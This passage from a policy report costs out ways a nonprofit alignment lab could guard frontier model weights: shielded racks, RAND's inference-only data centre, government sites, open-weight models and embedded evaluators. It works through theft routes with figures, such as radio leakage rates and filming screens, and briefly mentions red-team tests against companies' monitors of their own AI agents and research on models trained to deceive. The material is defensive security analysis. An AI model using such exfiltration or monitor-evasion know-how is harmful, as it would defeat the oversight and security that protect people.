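MIRI assumes what cryptographers call a covert adversary, someone who will cheat only if the risk of being caught is low. A government that had signed an agreement might behave like this, because one discovery would expose it. But once a foreign intelligence service has a working copy of the weights, it may not care much if the lab finds out. MIRI acknowledges that in ordinary security, the defender loses if a single theft succeeds.

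Some of the defences depend on the adversary's caution. Surprise inspections and sensors whose sensitivity is secret work partly by deterrence, and a spy who can leave the country is harder to deter. MIRI also calculates the limit on the leak rate for a thief who transmits quietly, so the limit is weaker against one who doesn't. Suppose the lab's shielding and noise are set to hold a quiet thief to 1,000 bits a second over a billion hertz. A thief who doesn't mind being noticed and transmits with 1,000 times the power could send about a million bits a second and have a useful copy in nine days (derived).

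The listening antenna should pick up a signal this strong almost at once, which would give the lab days to cut the power. The lab owns the machines, so it can switch them off without asking anyone, whereas an inspector under an international agreement might have to argue with the owner first. The lab would need somebody on duty at all hours with the authority to stop every experiment, and a rule that nobody gets blamed for a false alarm.

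The lab has other advantages over MIRI's inspectors, who have to work in a building the suspect owns. The suspect could have put receivers in the walls or hidden devices in the servers. A lab chooses its own building and suppliers, and a thief has to get both a transmitter and a receiver past its guards, unless the transmitter is only software. Attackers, especially states, could still tamper with equipment before it is delivered.

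The physics therefore applies to theft, but the claim that defence has the upper hand applies only if the lab can respond quickly. Even then, the claim is untested. MIRI's study was a three-week review of published research, and nobody has built the design, which could fail in practice because of one badly fitted door. MIRI says that parties to an agreement would probably want to build and attack a prototype before trusting it.

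If time is short, MIRI would start with the fast routes that need no hidden hardware. It calls radio signals from standard components and signals in power lines the most critical. This order also suits a small nonprofit, which could control the surrounding rooms, install a metal enclosure and power filters, and pay radio engineers to try to receive a test signal from outside. The jammers, water tanks and glass plates could wait until the lab knew how much signal still got through.

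## Secure data centres: RAND's inference-only design and a government-owned site

MIRI's defences are for existing racks. Two other proposals start with a new building and aim for SL5. RAND has designed a data centre that only runs trained models. Nevo, who helped write RAND's 2024 report on model weights, wants the US government to work up to sites that could handle frontier AI at full scale.

### How RAND's design works

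RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a data centre used only for inference, which means running a trained model to get answers. The design relies on three techniques.

The design divides the system into strictly separated parts. The machines that receive questions, for example, don't need the weights and don't hold them, so an intruder who took over one of those machines wouldn't find the weights there.

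Data diodes, links that can carry data in only one direction, connect the parts. A common kind is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a sensor at the other. No software fault can reverse it, because it has no hardware for sending data back. Ordinary network software relies on the receiver to confirm what has arrived. The sender can't get that confirmation across a diode, so it has to add redundant data in case some is lost.

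A centre that answers questions needs at least one link in and one link out, and a thief could still hide weights in the outgoing answers. An accomplice with permission to send questions and read answers could also communicate with malicious code inside. The diodes reduce the number of routes a lab has to watch, but the lab would still need to limit how much data leaves over the outgoing link.

The third technique is formal verification. Engineers specify mathematically what a component may do, then prove that it can't do anything else, whereas ordinary testing covers only the cases somebody thought to try. RAND applies this to the rules for passing data between parts and to the most critical components, down to their circuits. A proof covers only what the engineers specified, so a proof about the messages a component sends wouldn't rule out a leak by radio. Proofs also get much harder as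 a component grows, which is a good reason to leave out any feature the data centre doesn't need.

Comer (of RAND) and Young (2026) made similar choices in an exercise they describe in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*. They listed the steps an AI data centre has to carry out, cut as many as they could, and worked out what constraints the rest needed. The last column below is an inference from their choices.

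| Topic | Comer and Young's choice | What users give up |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Intermittent, for work that can wait | Immediate answers |
| Software and connections | Fixed software, no networking | New tools, updates and the internet |
| Design | Custom and special-purpose | Cheap standard equipment |
| Materials | Few physical inputs | Quick repairs and upgrades |
| People | As few on site as possible | Hands-on work with the machines |

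Comer and Young concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has limited benefit. The draft SL5 standard takes a similar approach, because it lets staff train and alter models inside the protected area.

### Whether anyone could build it today

RAND says builders could start now with proven technology. Two years earlier, it had judged that no one could yet achieve SL5, and the March 2026 draft standard calls for chip features that nobody sells.

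These positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because fixed software leaves less to defend. The draft standard, for instance, has to cover an intruder who runs approved operations in a harmful order. If the software never changes, the set of permitted operations is small and known in advance, and engineers could check it once. Commercial AI chips would remain a weakness, since a lab can't inspect them fully. But a tampered chip could corrupt the model's answers more easily than it could steal the weights, which it would have to get past the partitions and out through the one-way link, or through the shielding around the racks.

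RAND's claim is about technology, and a lab could not simply order such a building. RAND recommends starting work on detailed designs and prototypes. The SL5 label describes only what the designers intended until someone has built such a data centre and a skilled team has attacked it.

RAND's summary of the design gives no price, but the custom engineering could easily cost a small lab more than its chips. Assuming 40 engineers worked on it for three years at $500,000 each a year, it would cost $60 million, nearly twice the $32 million for the small site's racks. Spread across the racks, that is $7.5 million each at the small site and $60,000 each at the large one. If ten organisations shared one design, each would pay $6 million, so a nonprofit has a strong reason not to be the first and only customer.

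### How much alignment research would fit inside

RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but accepts that its restrictions make it unsuitable for many other uses. Alignment research often involves changing the model or the code around it. The table gives a judgement on each kind of work.

| Research | Possible in an inference-only building? |
|---|---|
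| Asking the model test questions | Yes, with delays |
| Watching it act as an agent | Only with simulated tools installed in advance |
| Recording its internal activity | Only if the designers included a recording function |
| Altering that activity to see what changes | Only if the designers included that too |
| Fine-tuning it to misbehave | No |
| Training a new model | No |

Even test questions would take longer, because many depend on the answers to earlier ones. If a program needed 200 rounds, each based on the last, to find a prompt that makes the model misbehave, it would take 3 hours 20 minutes at one exchange a minute, just over eight days at one an hour, and 200 days at one a day. The number of rounds and the intervals are assumptions.

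Interpretability researchers only need to observe the model, not change its weights, so a lab could ask the designers to build in a recording instrument. But interpretability methods change quickly, and the designers would have to guess which measurements researchers will want. If the operator approved new software twice a year (assumed), a researcher who found a mistake in the instrument would wait three months on average for a correction (derived).

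The designers could also add a fixed fine-tuning function. Researchers would send in examples, and the fine-tuned model would never leave the data centre. This would make the data centre more useful to an alignment lab, but it would depart from RAND's inference-only design. Somebody would have to screen the examples, and engineers would have to verify the training software too.

The current design suits an organisation that mainly tests finished models. An alignment lab that moved everything into it would give up much of the work it wanted the weights for.

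### Nevo's national programme

Nevo wants the government to develop the tools for SL5 over two to three years, even if nobody has to use all of them at once. The White House would coordinate work on software, hardware, personnel, buildings and security operations. Nevo proposes three stages for the buildings.

1. Federal agencies study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible. They look at existing government and commercial sites they might convert, and at construction requirements and legal powers.
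2. The Department of Defense or the Department of Energy funds or builds small pilots that run models but can't carry out the main stage of training.
3. The government builds full-scale sites with industry. It owns them, and public-private partnerships operate them, as at the Energy Department's national laboratories.

The pilots would let engineers test individual protections and train staff before anyone committed to a large building. They would also run sensitive government work, and could house a model found after training to need much stronger protection. RAND's inference centre looks like a good candidate for this stage, so the two proposals are more compatible than their difference in scale suggests.

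Nevo puts the full-scale stage at "tens of billions" of dollars. Even at $20 billion, the lowest natural reading, it would cost five times as much as the large site's hardware and 125 times as much as Resolution's grant (derived). Much of the money would presumably buy computers, power and cooling that any frontier site needs; Abecassis and colleagues projected $10.8 billion for the leading cluster of 2027. Nevo gives no breakdown, so readers can't tell how much of the total is for security.

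The supply of parts might be a constraint as well as money. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covers a 2025 warning that China could quietly delay shipments of generators, transformers and other parts that American data centres need. A site with eight racks could keep spares more easily than one with thousands.

Nevo doesn't expect companies to build such sites by themselves, partly because of competition. Another reason is that if a foreign state planted a backdoor for use in wartime, it would not hurt the company's profits in peacetime. A nonprofit doesn't face the same competition, but other people would still bear most of the harm from a theft.

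### What only a government can supply

Nevo thinks a highly secure AI data centre is unlikely without US government support. The case for government help is strongest where it depends on secret information or legal powers, which a lab can't buy.

Intelligence agencies can learn which labs a foreign intelligence service is targeting and warn them. Nevo wants the agencies to set up a dedicated programme for this and to speed up security clearances so that key lab staff can receive the warnings. Labs can gain some of this expertise by hiring former intelligence officers, who know how spies work but no longer see new intelligence reports. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that labs are doing this.

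Vetting has a similar limit. When a Californian employer commissions an outside investigation of a job candidate, state law requires it to disclose the scope, get written consent and let the candidate request a copy of the report. Just Security cites Senate testimony that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a suspected spy would learn what the investigators knew. If the government did the vetting, it could keep the file and send the lab only a recommendation.

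Nevo proposes attack exercises every three months, led by the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's Cyber Command and the CIA. The teams would use software flaws unknown to the software's makers, break into buildings, deceive staff and try out employees' credentials. Nevo argues that commercial testers can't reproduce a state's most advanced techniques. That is probably right, but every use of a secret flaw risks exposing it, so the agencies would have to choose their targets carefully and might not give priority to a 200-person nonprofit.

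The government also has technology for making hardware tamper-resistant, some of which it has declined to share. RAND's list of threats includes armed break-ins and military takeover. Private guards can delay a small armed group, but defending against soldiers is the state's responsibility.

Other writers would give the government a larger role. War on the Rocks (2025) compares advanced AI labs to private nuclear facilities and argues that commercial companies can't protect themselves from Chinese espionage and sabotage. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, say the federal government must treat the labs' security as its own responsibility instead of a private business decision.

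Private companies run American nuclear power plants under federal security rules, and Nevo cites the nuclear regulator as a precedent for special laws on staff screening. A similar arrangement could give an AI site official vetting, warnings and tests without government ownership, and leave the lab in charge of its research.

### What the US government has done since

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump ordered several things close to Nevo's proposals.

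| Nevo's proposal | Trump's order | What the order leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Study of an SL5 data centre | A roadmap within 90 days that should include high-security AI computing facilities | Whether they would meet SL5 |
| Inference-only pilots | An AI test range for national security uses | Whether it would test building security |
| Full-scale government sites | Same roadmap | Size, cost and owner |
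| Attack tests every three months | Joint exercises with willing companies | How often, and which techniques |
| Threat warnings and help with vetting | Both, for willing companies | Who qualifies |
| Research on secure hardware | Joint research that companies can't do alone | Which technologies |

The deadlines were about 3 September for the roadmap and 3 October for the partnerships with companies. The facilities are for the military, the intelligence agencies and other national security users, and they are "subject to the availability of appropriations", which means Congress has to provide the money. Trump offered the partnerships to "private-sector companies", so a nonprofit would have to ask whether it is included.

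At NIST's July workshop, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main AI testing body, presented a framework for a data-centre security standard. An official from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence gave the opening remarks, and staff from the Defense Department's supercomputing programme led the discussion of buildings.

A pilot would do the most to fill the gap in evidence on cost. *After Mythos*, a May 2026 IAPS memo by Rosen and Covino, proposes that the government and industry launch a small secure inference pilot to test feasibility and cost. It also proposes that the Energy Department buy computing power and negotiate access to frontier models for government-run safety research in secure environments. The Energy Department proposal is the closest of all these plans to what an alignment lab needs.

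### Whether any design could hold off a determined state

Some security practitioners think SL5 sets an unrealistic goal. One version of the goal is an 80 to 90 per cent chance of keeping the weights from a state's top-priority operation for two years. The sceptics say no measures could achieve this for weights that are in use, because the strongest spy agencies have methods that are missing from RAND's list. If the model is created at all, they would put more effort into limiting the damage after a theft.

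They also doubt that any lab would accept the necessary control of suppliers and isolation. In their experience, organisations that ask for very high security refuse the measures it requires, install something weaker and call it equivalent.

The record so far supports this second complaint. RAND published its levels in 2024, and on 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic disputes how the reviews have been described and says that RAND carried them out without access to its internal systems. Even so, the reported level fits what Anthropic admitted in August about its own security.

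The first complaint is harder to judge because the best evidence is secret. The sceptics may well be right about a state willing to spend anything, but a defence that eventually fails can still be worth having, because states have to choose their targets. On RAND's budgets, a building that only a top-priority operation could defeat would raise the cost of a theft up to a hundredfold, from $10 million to $1 billion (derived), and the thief would have to give up some other important operation.

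Delaying a theft is also valuable. In May, Rosen and Covino estimated that China's AI industry was seven to eight months behind the American frontier, and the gap may have narrowed since. If a secret model keeps its lead for about eight months, the risk during those months matters most. The table is based on a constant chance of theft over time.

| Chance of theft within two years (assumed) | Chance within eight months (derived) |
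|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 7 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 21 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 54 per cent |

Even someone who thinks a theft within two years is 90 per cent likely should expect a nearly 50 per cent chance that the weights won't be stolen in the first eight months. That chance could be lower if the attacker was already inside a supplier when the building opened, or higher if the operation took a year to prepare.

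This is a good argument for spending some money on defence against states, but it doesn't show that SL5 is worth any price. A lab should also plan for failure, for instance by deciding in advance whom to warn after a theft. It could also decline to make a version of a model so dangerous that a 7 per cent chance of theft would be unacceptable.

### What a nonprofit could do

The reference lab could build the inference centre itself. Its small site is about the right size for a pilot, and the lab can tolerate slow answers because it has no customers. But it would have to pay for the engineering, keep guards and custodians on site, and do its fine-tuning elsewhere. Without government help, it would also lack the warnings, official vetting and state-level tests that SL5 probably needs.

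A donor might do more good by paying for a prototype that other organisations could copy. Building it would also produce the cost figures missing from both proposals. Philanthropic gifts and grants helped pay for RAND's study, so funding a prototype would be a natural next step.

**Renting space in a government site** would spread the fixed costs among its users. If the reference lab used a tenth of a shared site, it would pay $5 million of the $50 million a year for an SL4 security team (share assumed, cost derived). Renting the equivalent of eight racks might add $6.4 million a year, if the government charged only for hardware depreciation (derived).

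The lab would also lose some independence. The government could decide who entered, which projects had priority and perhaps what researchers published. It might not admit foreign staff. The company lending the model would have to agree to keep a copy on a government-controlled machine, and might want a guarantee that government agencies wouldn't use the model for their own purposes. The lab couldn't plan around such a site until the government had opened one and said whether outsiders could use it.

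**Doing neither for now** is probably the sensible choice for a borrowed model. If the lender protects the original at about SL3, keeping the nonprofit's copy in an SL5 building does little to keep the model from a foreign state, which can try to steal the original instead. Other copies may be even easier to reach. Thiergart said in *Security* in 2025 that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own laptops. The nonprofit should still at least match the lender's protection, because its copy gives thieves another target.

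The answer would change if the lender moved its own copies to SL5, or if the nonprofit created a version far more dangerous than the original. The nonprofit could prepare for the first case by agreeing with the lender to return or destroy its copy if it couldn't reach SL5 within a fixed time.

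## Doing alignment research without holding secret weights

A nonprofit can avoid becoming another target for thieves by not holding secret weights. It could work on open-weight models, which anyone may download, or send its researchers to work inside a company that already guards its models. With either option, it wouldn't need the secure building or most of the security team, but each limits what the researchers can study.

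### How far open-weight models trail

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts old and new models on a common scale. It measures how far behind each open-weight model is by finding the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

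The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Raschka points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case the gap to the best existing model is longer.

Open-weight models are further behind closed models in cybersecurity than in general ability. On its index of general ability, the research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, on which the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own hacking tests on two slightly older open-weight models. Its *How Far Behind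 the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

Barry's estimate dates from October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, but Kimi may not have narrowed the gap in hacking. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing it.

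The measured lag between open and closed models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 benchmarks, estimates the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, even unintentionally, so the private tests are probably a better guide for a researcher who wants to use an open-weight model in place of a closed one.

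### What researchers can learn from them

A three-month lag matters less than it seems because research also takes time. If a project takes six months (assumed), a lab that starts with the newest closed model finishes with results about abilities that were new six months earlier, compared with nine months earlier (derived) for a lab that starts with an open-weight model three months behind. If the lab with the closed model first had to spend three months securing its copy, it would lose its advantage on that project, but it could reuse the secure site for the next one.

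Model size shouldn't be an obstacle. Kimi K3.1 Pro has roughly three trillion parameters, or about three terabytes at one byte each (derived). MIRI's figure is more than two copies of the largest frontier models per rack, so the reference lab's small site could probably run several copies at once.

The table gives a judgement on which questions a lab could answer this way.

| Question | Would an open-weight model do? | Reason |
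|---|---|---|
| Does an interpretability method work? | Yes | Researchers can read and change every weight |
| Can a user strip out safety training by fine-tuning? | Yes | Researchers can try it without anyone's permission |
| Can researchers train a model to deceive, then detect it? | Mostly | They control the fine-tuning, but seldom have the original training data |
| Do new kinds of misbehaviour appear as models improve? | Months late | The newest closed models show them first |
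| Is a company's latest model safe to release? | No | The answer depends on that model |
| Would a company notice its own AI agents misbehaving? | No | The monitoring runs inside the company |

Even where the table has a yes, a finding may not carry over to closed models, because developers train their models differently. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* covers tests by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky hacking and biology tasks. Researchers studying why models refuse such requests would learn little from it. The difference probably matters less for interpretability, because a method that works on several open-weight models from different developers has a fair chance of working on a closed one, though someone with access to the closed model still has to check.

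### Working inside a company

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving what it calls employee-like access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. They work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company doesn't want to publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions.

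*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR publishes its own risk assessments and that Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can, however, require redactions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers speed up. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and tell readers when a finding depended heavily on redacted material.

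Redactions mattered much less in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions marked in the text, the redacted material wasn't important to METR's conclusions. The autumn assessment dealt with how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, a more commercially sensitive subject.

Researchers working inside a lab can answer the questions they can't answer with open-weight models. METR's *Updates* list two exercises, one at Anthropic in March and one at OpenAI in October, in which testers spent three weeks attacking the company's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found new vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that embedded evaluators can observe models during training and talk to the people who make decisions about them.

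These arrangements are for evaluating companies, but an alignment lab mostly wants to run experiments. Employee-like access also may not include the weights, since few of Anthropic's own employees can reach them. Six places would accommodate only 12 per cent of the 50 researchers that the reference lab might otherwise put in a secure enclave (derived).

### How risk rises with access

A company's willingness to give outsiders access depends partly on what they could steal. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, sets out the risks. The researchers held three workshops and consulted 39 experts in all, with support from Google. The table's first two columns follow the paper's definitions, and the last is an inference from its list of risks.

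| Access | What the outsider gets | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to questions | Distillation, or a thief using the evaluator's stolen login |
| Grey-box | Limited internal data, such as the model's scores for each possible next token | Faster distillation, because each answer reveals more |
| White-box | Weights, architecture, training data and development documents | Theft of the whole model, or tampering with it |

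RUSI's framework divides access more finely, into six types, and rates the severity of seven risks for each. The risks include theft, accidental exposure and access that continues after the evaluator no longer needs it. Hurel and colleagues assign each safeguard to the developer, the evaluator or both. A nonprofit could use this division to negotiate which protections the company will pay for.

They describe a stand-off in which developers restrict access because they fear leaks, and evaluators then lack the information to do their job properly. Two leaks from the early years of open-weight models help explain the fear. In January 2024 a 70-billion-parameter model leaked from the French company Mistral, reportedly through an employee of another firm that had received a copy. Meta had earlier planned to release LLaMA gradually to researchers and partners, but it leaked within a week of the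 announcement.

### Secure rooms for outside researchers

Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish recount both leaks and think that companies may respond by giving outsiders only black-box access. They argue that this would prevent leaks but would not be worth the harm to research, because black-box access allows only shallow, unreliable tests and rules out almost all interpretability work.

One proposal is to build secure reading rooms, modelled on SCIFs, where researchers would hand in their phones and then work freely. The rooms could be in universities or cities with many AI researchers. If a room contained only terminals connected to the AI company's computers, the nonprofit would never hold a copy of the weights. If the room had its own chips, somebody would have to guard a second copy there.

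A cheaper version uses laptops that have almost no software of their own and connect to the company's research system. The laptops have no ports, so the user can see a screen and type but can't plug in a drive. Volkov and colleagues would also have the company watch for unusual activity and lock suspicious machines remotely.

Researchers using the laptop keep their phones, which they can't do in the room, so they could film the screen. If the research system let users display raw weights at 3 kilobytes per screen, a phone filming 30 screens a second would record a useful 100-gigabyte copy in about 13 days of continuous filming (screen capacity and speed assumed, time derived). The company would have to stop the system from displaying raw weights or make researchers use a room.

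Volkov and colleagues expect secure rooms to be cost-effective but leave the costing for later. They also leave open whether working in one would cut productivity by 20, 50 or 90 per cent. For ten researchers who each cost $500,000 a year, the annual loss would be $1 million, $2.5 million or $4.5 million out of $5 million (derived). That loss would count against any money the lab saved by using a secure room.

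### The dispute over depending on companies

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and any authority it has at Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with ties as close as some of these would have to withdraw from an audit.

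Gyges wrote in September, before the arrangement began. Anthropic has no veto, and METR depends on donations and takes only model access and free usage from the companies, which answers some of the criticism. But Anthropic can still end the arrangement, and the November redactions show that it can hide much of the evidence while the arrangement lasts. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

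Losing access is a more serious problem for an inspector than for a researcher. A company that dislikes an inspector's findings can escape further scrutiny by withdrawing access, whereas a researcher who has to leave keeps the results already published. The redactions may hurt researchers more. A company might want to keep a better way of training a model to be honest secret, because it could also help a rival build a better product.

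Visitors also can't choose how the company trains its models. They can watch a training run, but they can't order a second one with different data to see whether the model would be more honest. A lab could try the experiment on a small model of its own, or by training an open-weight model further. But the small model may behave differently from a frontier model, and the open-weight model will already have behaviors from its original training.

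Borrowing weights solves only part of this problem. The borrower can fine-tune the model freely, but someone else has already trained it, and the lender can end the loan as easily as it can send visitors home. Only a lab that trains its own frontier model avoids both limits, but Resolution's entire $160 million grant would cover about 15 per cent of the projected cost of 2026's leading training run (derived).

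Open-weight models offer more independence, because nobody can take back a model that the lab has downloaded. But the lab still depends on companies to publish new ones. If Moonshot and its rivals stopped, the lab's models would fall steadily further behind the frontier. An American lab that avoided Chinese models would already be six months behind instead of three.

For most alignment projects, borrowing a company's weights therefore looks worse than developing methods on open-weight models and asking a company to let a few researchers test the best methods on its newest model. The case for borrowing is strongest when a project has to change a closed model's weights many times and no company will allow that on its own premises.

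### What the nonprofit would still have to protect

A lab that visits companies still learns confidential information that someone might want to steal. METR (2026) describes the precautions it takes at its own offices. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and refers to unreleased models by codenames such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model is meant. Only the people evaluating a model can see its answers. New staff go through background checks and practise deflecting awkward questions. METR protects its computers with hardware-key logins, approved devices and a list of permitted programs, and outside experts advise it on security.

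METR disclosed in August 2026 that someone had stolen a key for using public models and that attackers had later probed its systems methodically. It believes neither incident exposed sensitive information.

The table compares the costs the reference lab would still have to pay. It assumes that four security staff, costing $2 million a year in total, could run an office like METR's. The two dozen that RAND recommends at SL3 would cost $12 million a year.

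| Arrangement | What the nonprofit protects | Cost per year beyond the $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified open-weight models | Its computers, accounts and unpublished work | None |
| Questions sent to a closed model | Login keys and the model's answers | None |
| Six researchers inside a company | Their notes, conversations and knowledge of secret models | About $60,000 in the first year for vetting (derived) |
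| Ten researchers using a secure room | What they bring out of the room | $1 million to $4.5 million in lost work, and any rent (derived) |

The vetting figure uses the 40 hours per person assumed earlier for the most sensitive jobs. In the last three rows, the company pays to guard the weights, though a room with its own chips would need an agreement about who guards the copy there.

Open-weight models stop being cheap to protect if the lab makes them more dangerous. A version fine-tuned to help with biological weapons, for instance, would be a new secret that the lab alone would have to protect. A cap on outgoing data would do little to protect it if it were a small add-on file. The lab could do such work on one isolated machine and delete the results afterwards. If it wanted to keep them, it would need much of the security it had hoped to avoid.

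## A worked security budget for a nonprofit

The budget below shows what it would cost the reference lab to protect secret weights at SL3, SL4 and SL5, with either 8 racks or 1,000. AI companies don't publish what they spend on security, so the prices come from builders of secure rooms, the nuclear industry and studies of data centres.

### What the lab costs before security

The lab's 200 staff cost $100 million a year and its racks cost $4 million each. If it writes the racks off over four years, the yearly cost is:

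- **Small site:** $32 million ÷ 4 + $100 million = $108 million
- **Large site:** $4 billion ÷ 4 + $100 million = $1.1 billion

Both totals are this report's own calculations. Earlier calculations assumed that servers last five years. Four years is a better fit here because the higher annual cost roughly covers the return that the money could have earned elsewhere, as well as wear. Epoch AI allows for both by multiplying server prices by 0.24, which gives $960,000 a year for a $4 million rack, compared with $1 million using a four-year life.

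These sums leave out electricity and the building, but the result is close to estimates that include them. Epoch AI puts the full yearly cost of a very large AI data centre at $8.5 million per megawatt. A modern rack draws about 120 kilowatts, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026), so at that rate it would cost about $1.02 million a year (derived).

Other estimates are higher. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) gives a capital cost of $4.5 million per rack and running costs of $190,000 a year, which comes to $1.3 million a year over four years (derived). The building accounts for $240,000 of the capital cost per rack, or 5 per cent, and the computers for $3 million, so a lab could double what it spends on its building without changing the total much.

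Renting looks expensive except for short projects. In October 2025, cloud companies listed racks of this kind at $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year, though long contracts are presumably cheaper. At those list prices, renting eight racks would cost $53 million to $81 million a year, compared with $8 million a year to own them (derived). If government-grade hosting cost 30 per cent more (assumed), the range would be $69 million to $105 million. At the lowest list price, eight months' rent would buy a rack and its share of a data centre.

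### Prices for rooms, guards and testers

**Secure rooms.** A SCIF costs between $350 and $1,000 per square foot on average, according to Area Development's *Navigating the new era of SCIF construction* (2025). The small site might need 10,000 square feet for its racks and 50 researchers' desks, and the large one 50,000 (both assumed). At the top price, these spaces would cost $10 million and $50 million. The budget uses the bottom price for SL4. For SL3, it includes only a 2,000-square-foot isolated room, at $700,000.

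The large site's figure could be too low because it is based on keeping transformers, pumps and other equipment outside the secure area. If the whole building had to meet the standard and this doubled its cost, the extra cost would be $240 million instead of $50 million (derived).

Ready-made rooms won't provide enough cooling for AI racks. Adamo Security, a builder of SCIFs, sells a prefabricated server room from $210,000. Its five tons of cooling can remove about 18 kilowatts of heat, or 15 per cent of what one AI rack gives off (derived). A room like this might suit the servers that hold logs and encryption keys.

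**Guards.** A security post at an American nuclear plant costs an average of about $360,000 a year, all-in, according to *Security Investments Workshop* (Perkins, 2019), a presentation for the US nuclear industry's trade body. Assuming 30 per cent inflation since 2018, that is about $470,000. The budget uses the same $500,000 as earlier for a post staffed day and night by five guards. Their wages would be only part of this. Older figures from the American Action Forum, a think tank, put a nuclear guard's pay at about $50,000, before benefits and overheads.

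The number of guard posts depends on the building. Sandia National Laboratories' *Security by Design Light Water Small Modular Reactor* (2026) compares two ways to defend a hypothetical small reactor against an armed attack. The first needs 19 posts and 76 people. The second has gun ports built into the walls and needs 12 posts and 48 people. An earlier version of the second design had bullet-resistant enclosures at the building's corners, and replacing them with gun ports saved more than $8 million. The example supports IAPS's advice to design security in from the start, because needing fewer guards would save the lab their pay every year.

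At SL5, the budget includes Sandia's 12 posts for the large site and an assumed four for the small site. Sandia also recommends keeping offices outside the protected area so that fewer people need the strictest checks. An alignment lab could likewise seat everyone who doesn't work on the protected model outside that area.

Sandia's two lists of alarms, cameras, barriers and other security equipment total $6.0 million and $6.7 million. For the large site, the budget uses the second list without its radiation detectors, which comes to $6.1 million (derived). A small site inside a city building could also leave out the vehicle barriers and gun ports, reducing the total to $3.0 million (derived).

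**Engineers and outside testers.** Security engineers cost $500,000 a year, the same as other staff, and outside attack teams cost $10,000 per person per week. Both figures are assumptions. SL3 gets one exercise a year with five testers for eight weeks, at $400,000. SL4 gets ten testers for 20 weeks, at $2 million. SL5 gets an exercise every three months, as Nevo recommends, with 15 testers for eight weeks each, at $4.8 million a year in total. For comparison, an average nuclear plant spent $422,000 a year on drills and exercises, according to Perkins.

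### The budget

All figures are in millions of dollars a year. For rooms, alarms and barriers, each dollar of construction counts as 13 cents a year, which is Epoch AI's factor for buildings. The last column gives the source for each row.

| Item | SL3 small | SL3 large | SL4 small | SL4 large | SL5 small | SL5 large | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security team | 12.0 | 12.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | Derived. 24 people at SL3 and 100 at SL4 sourced from RAND; 100 at SL5 and pay assumed |
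| Guards | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | Derived. 12 posts at large SL5 sourced; other posts and price assumed |
| Secure rooms | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 6.5 | Derived. Price per square foot sourced; floor area assumed |
| Alarms, cameras, barriers | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Derived. Equipment prices sourced; choice of items assumed |
| Rack shielding | – | – | – | – | 0.3 | 4.9 | Derived. Parts sourced; $1 million for design and testing assumed |
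| Monitoring AI agents | 0.4 | 50.0 | 0.4 | 50.0 | 0.4 | 50.0 | Derived. 5 per cent of computing assumed |
| Vetting and staff monitoring | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 3.1 | Derived from assumed hours and prices |
| Outside attack tests | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 4.8 | Derived. Testers, weeks and price assumed |
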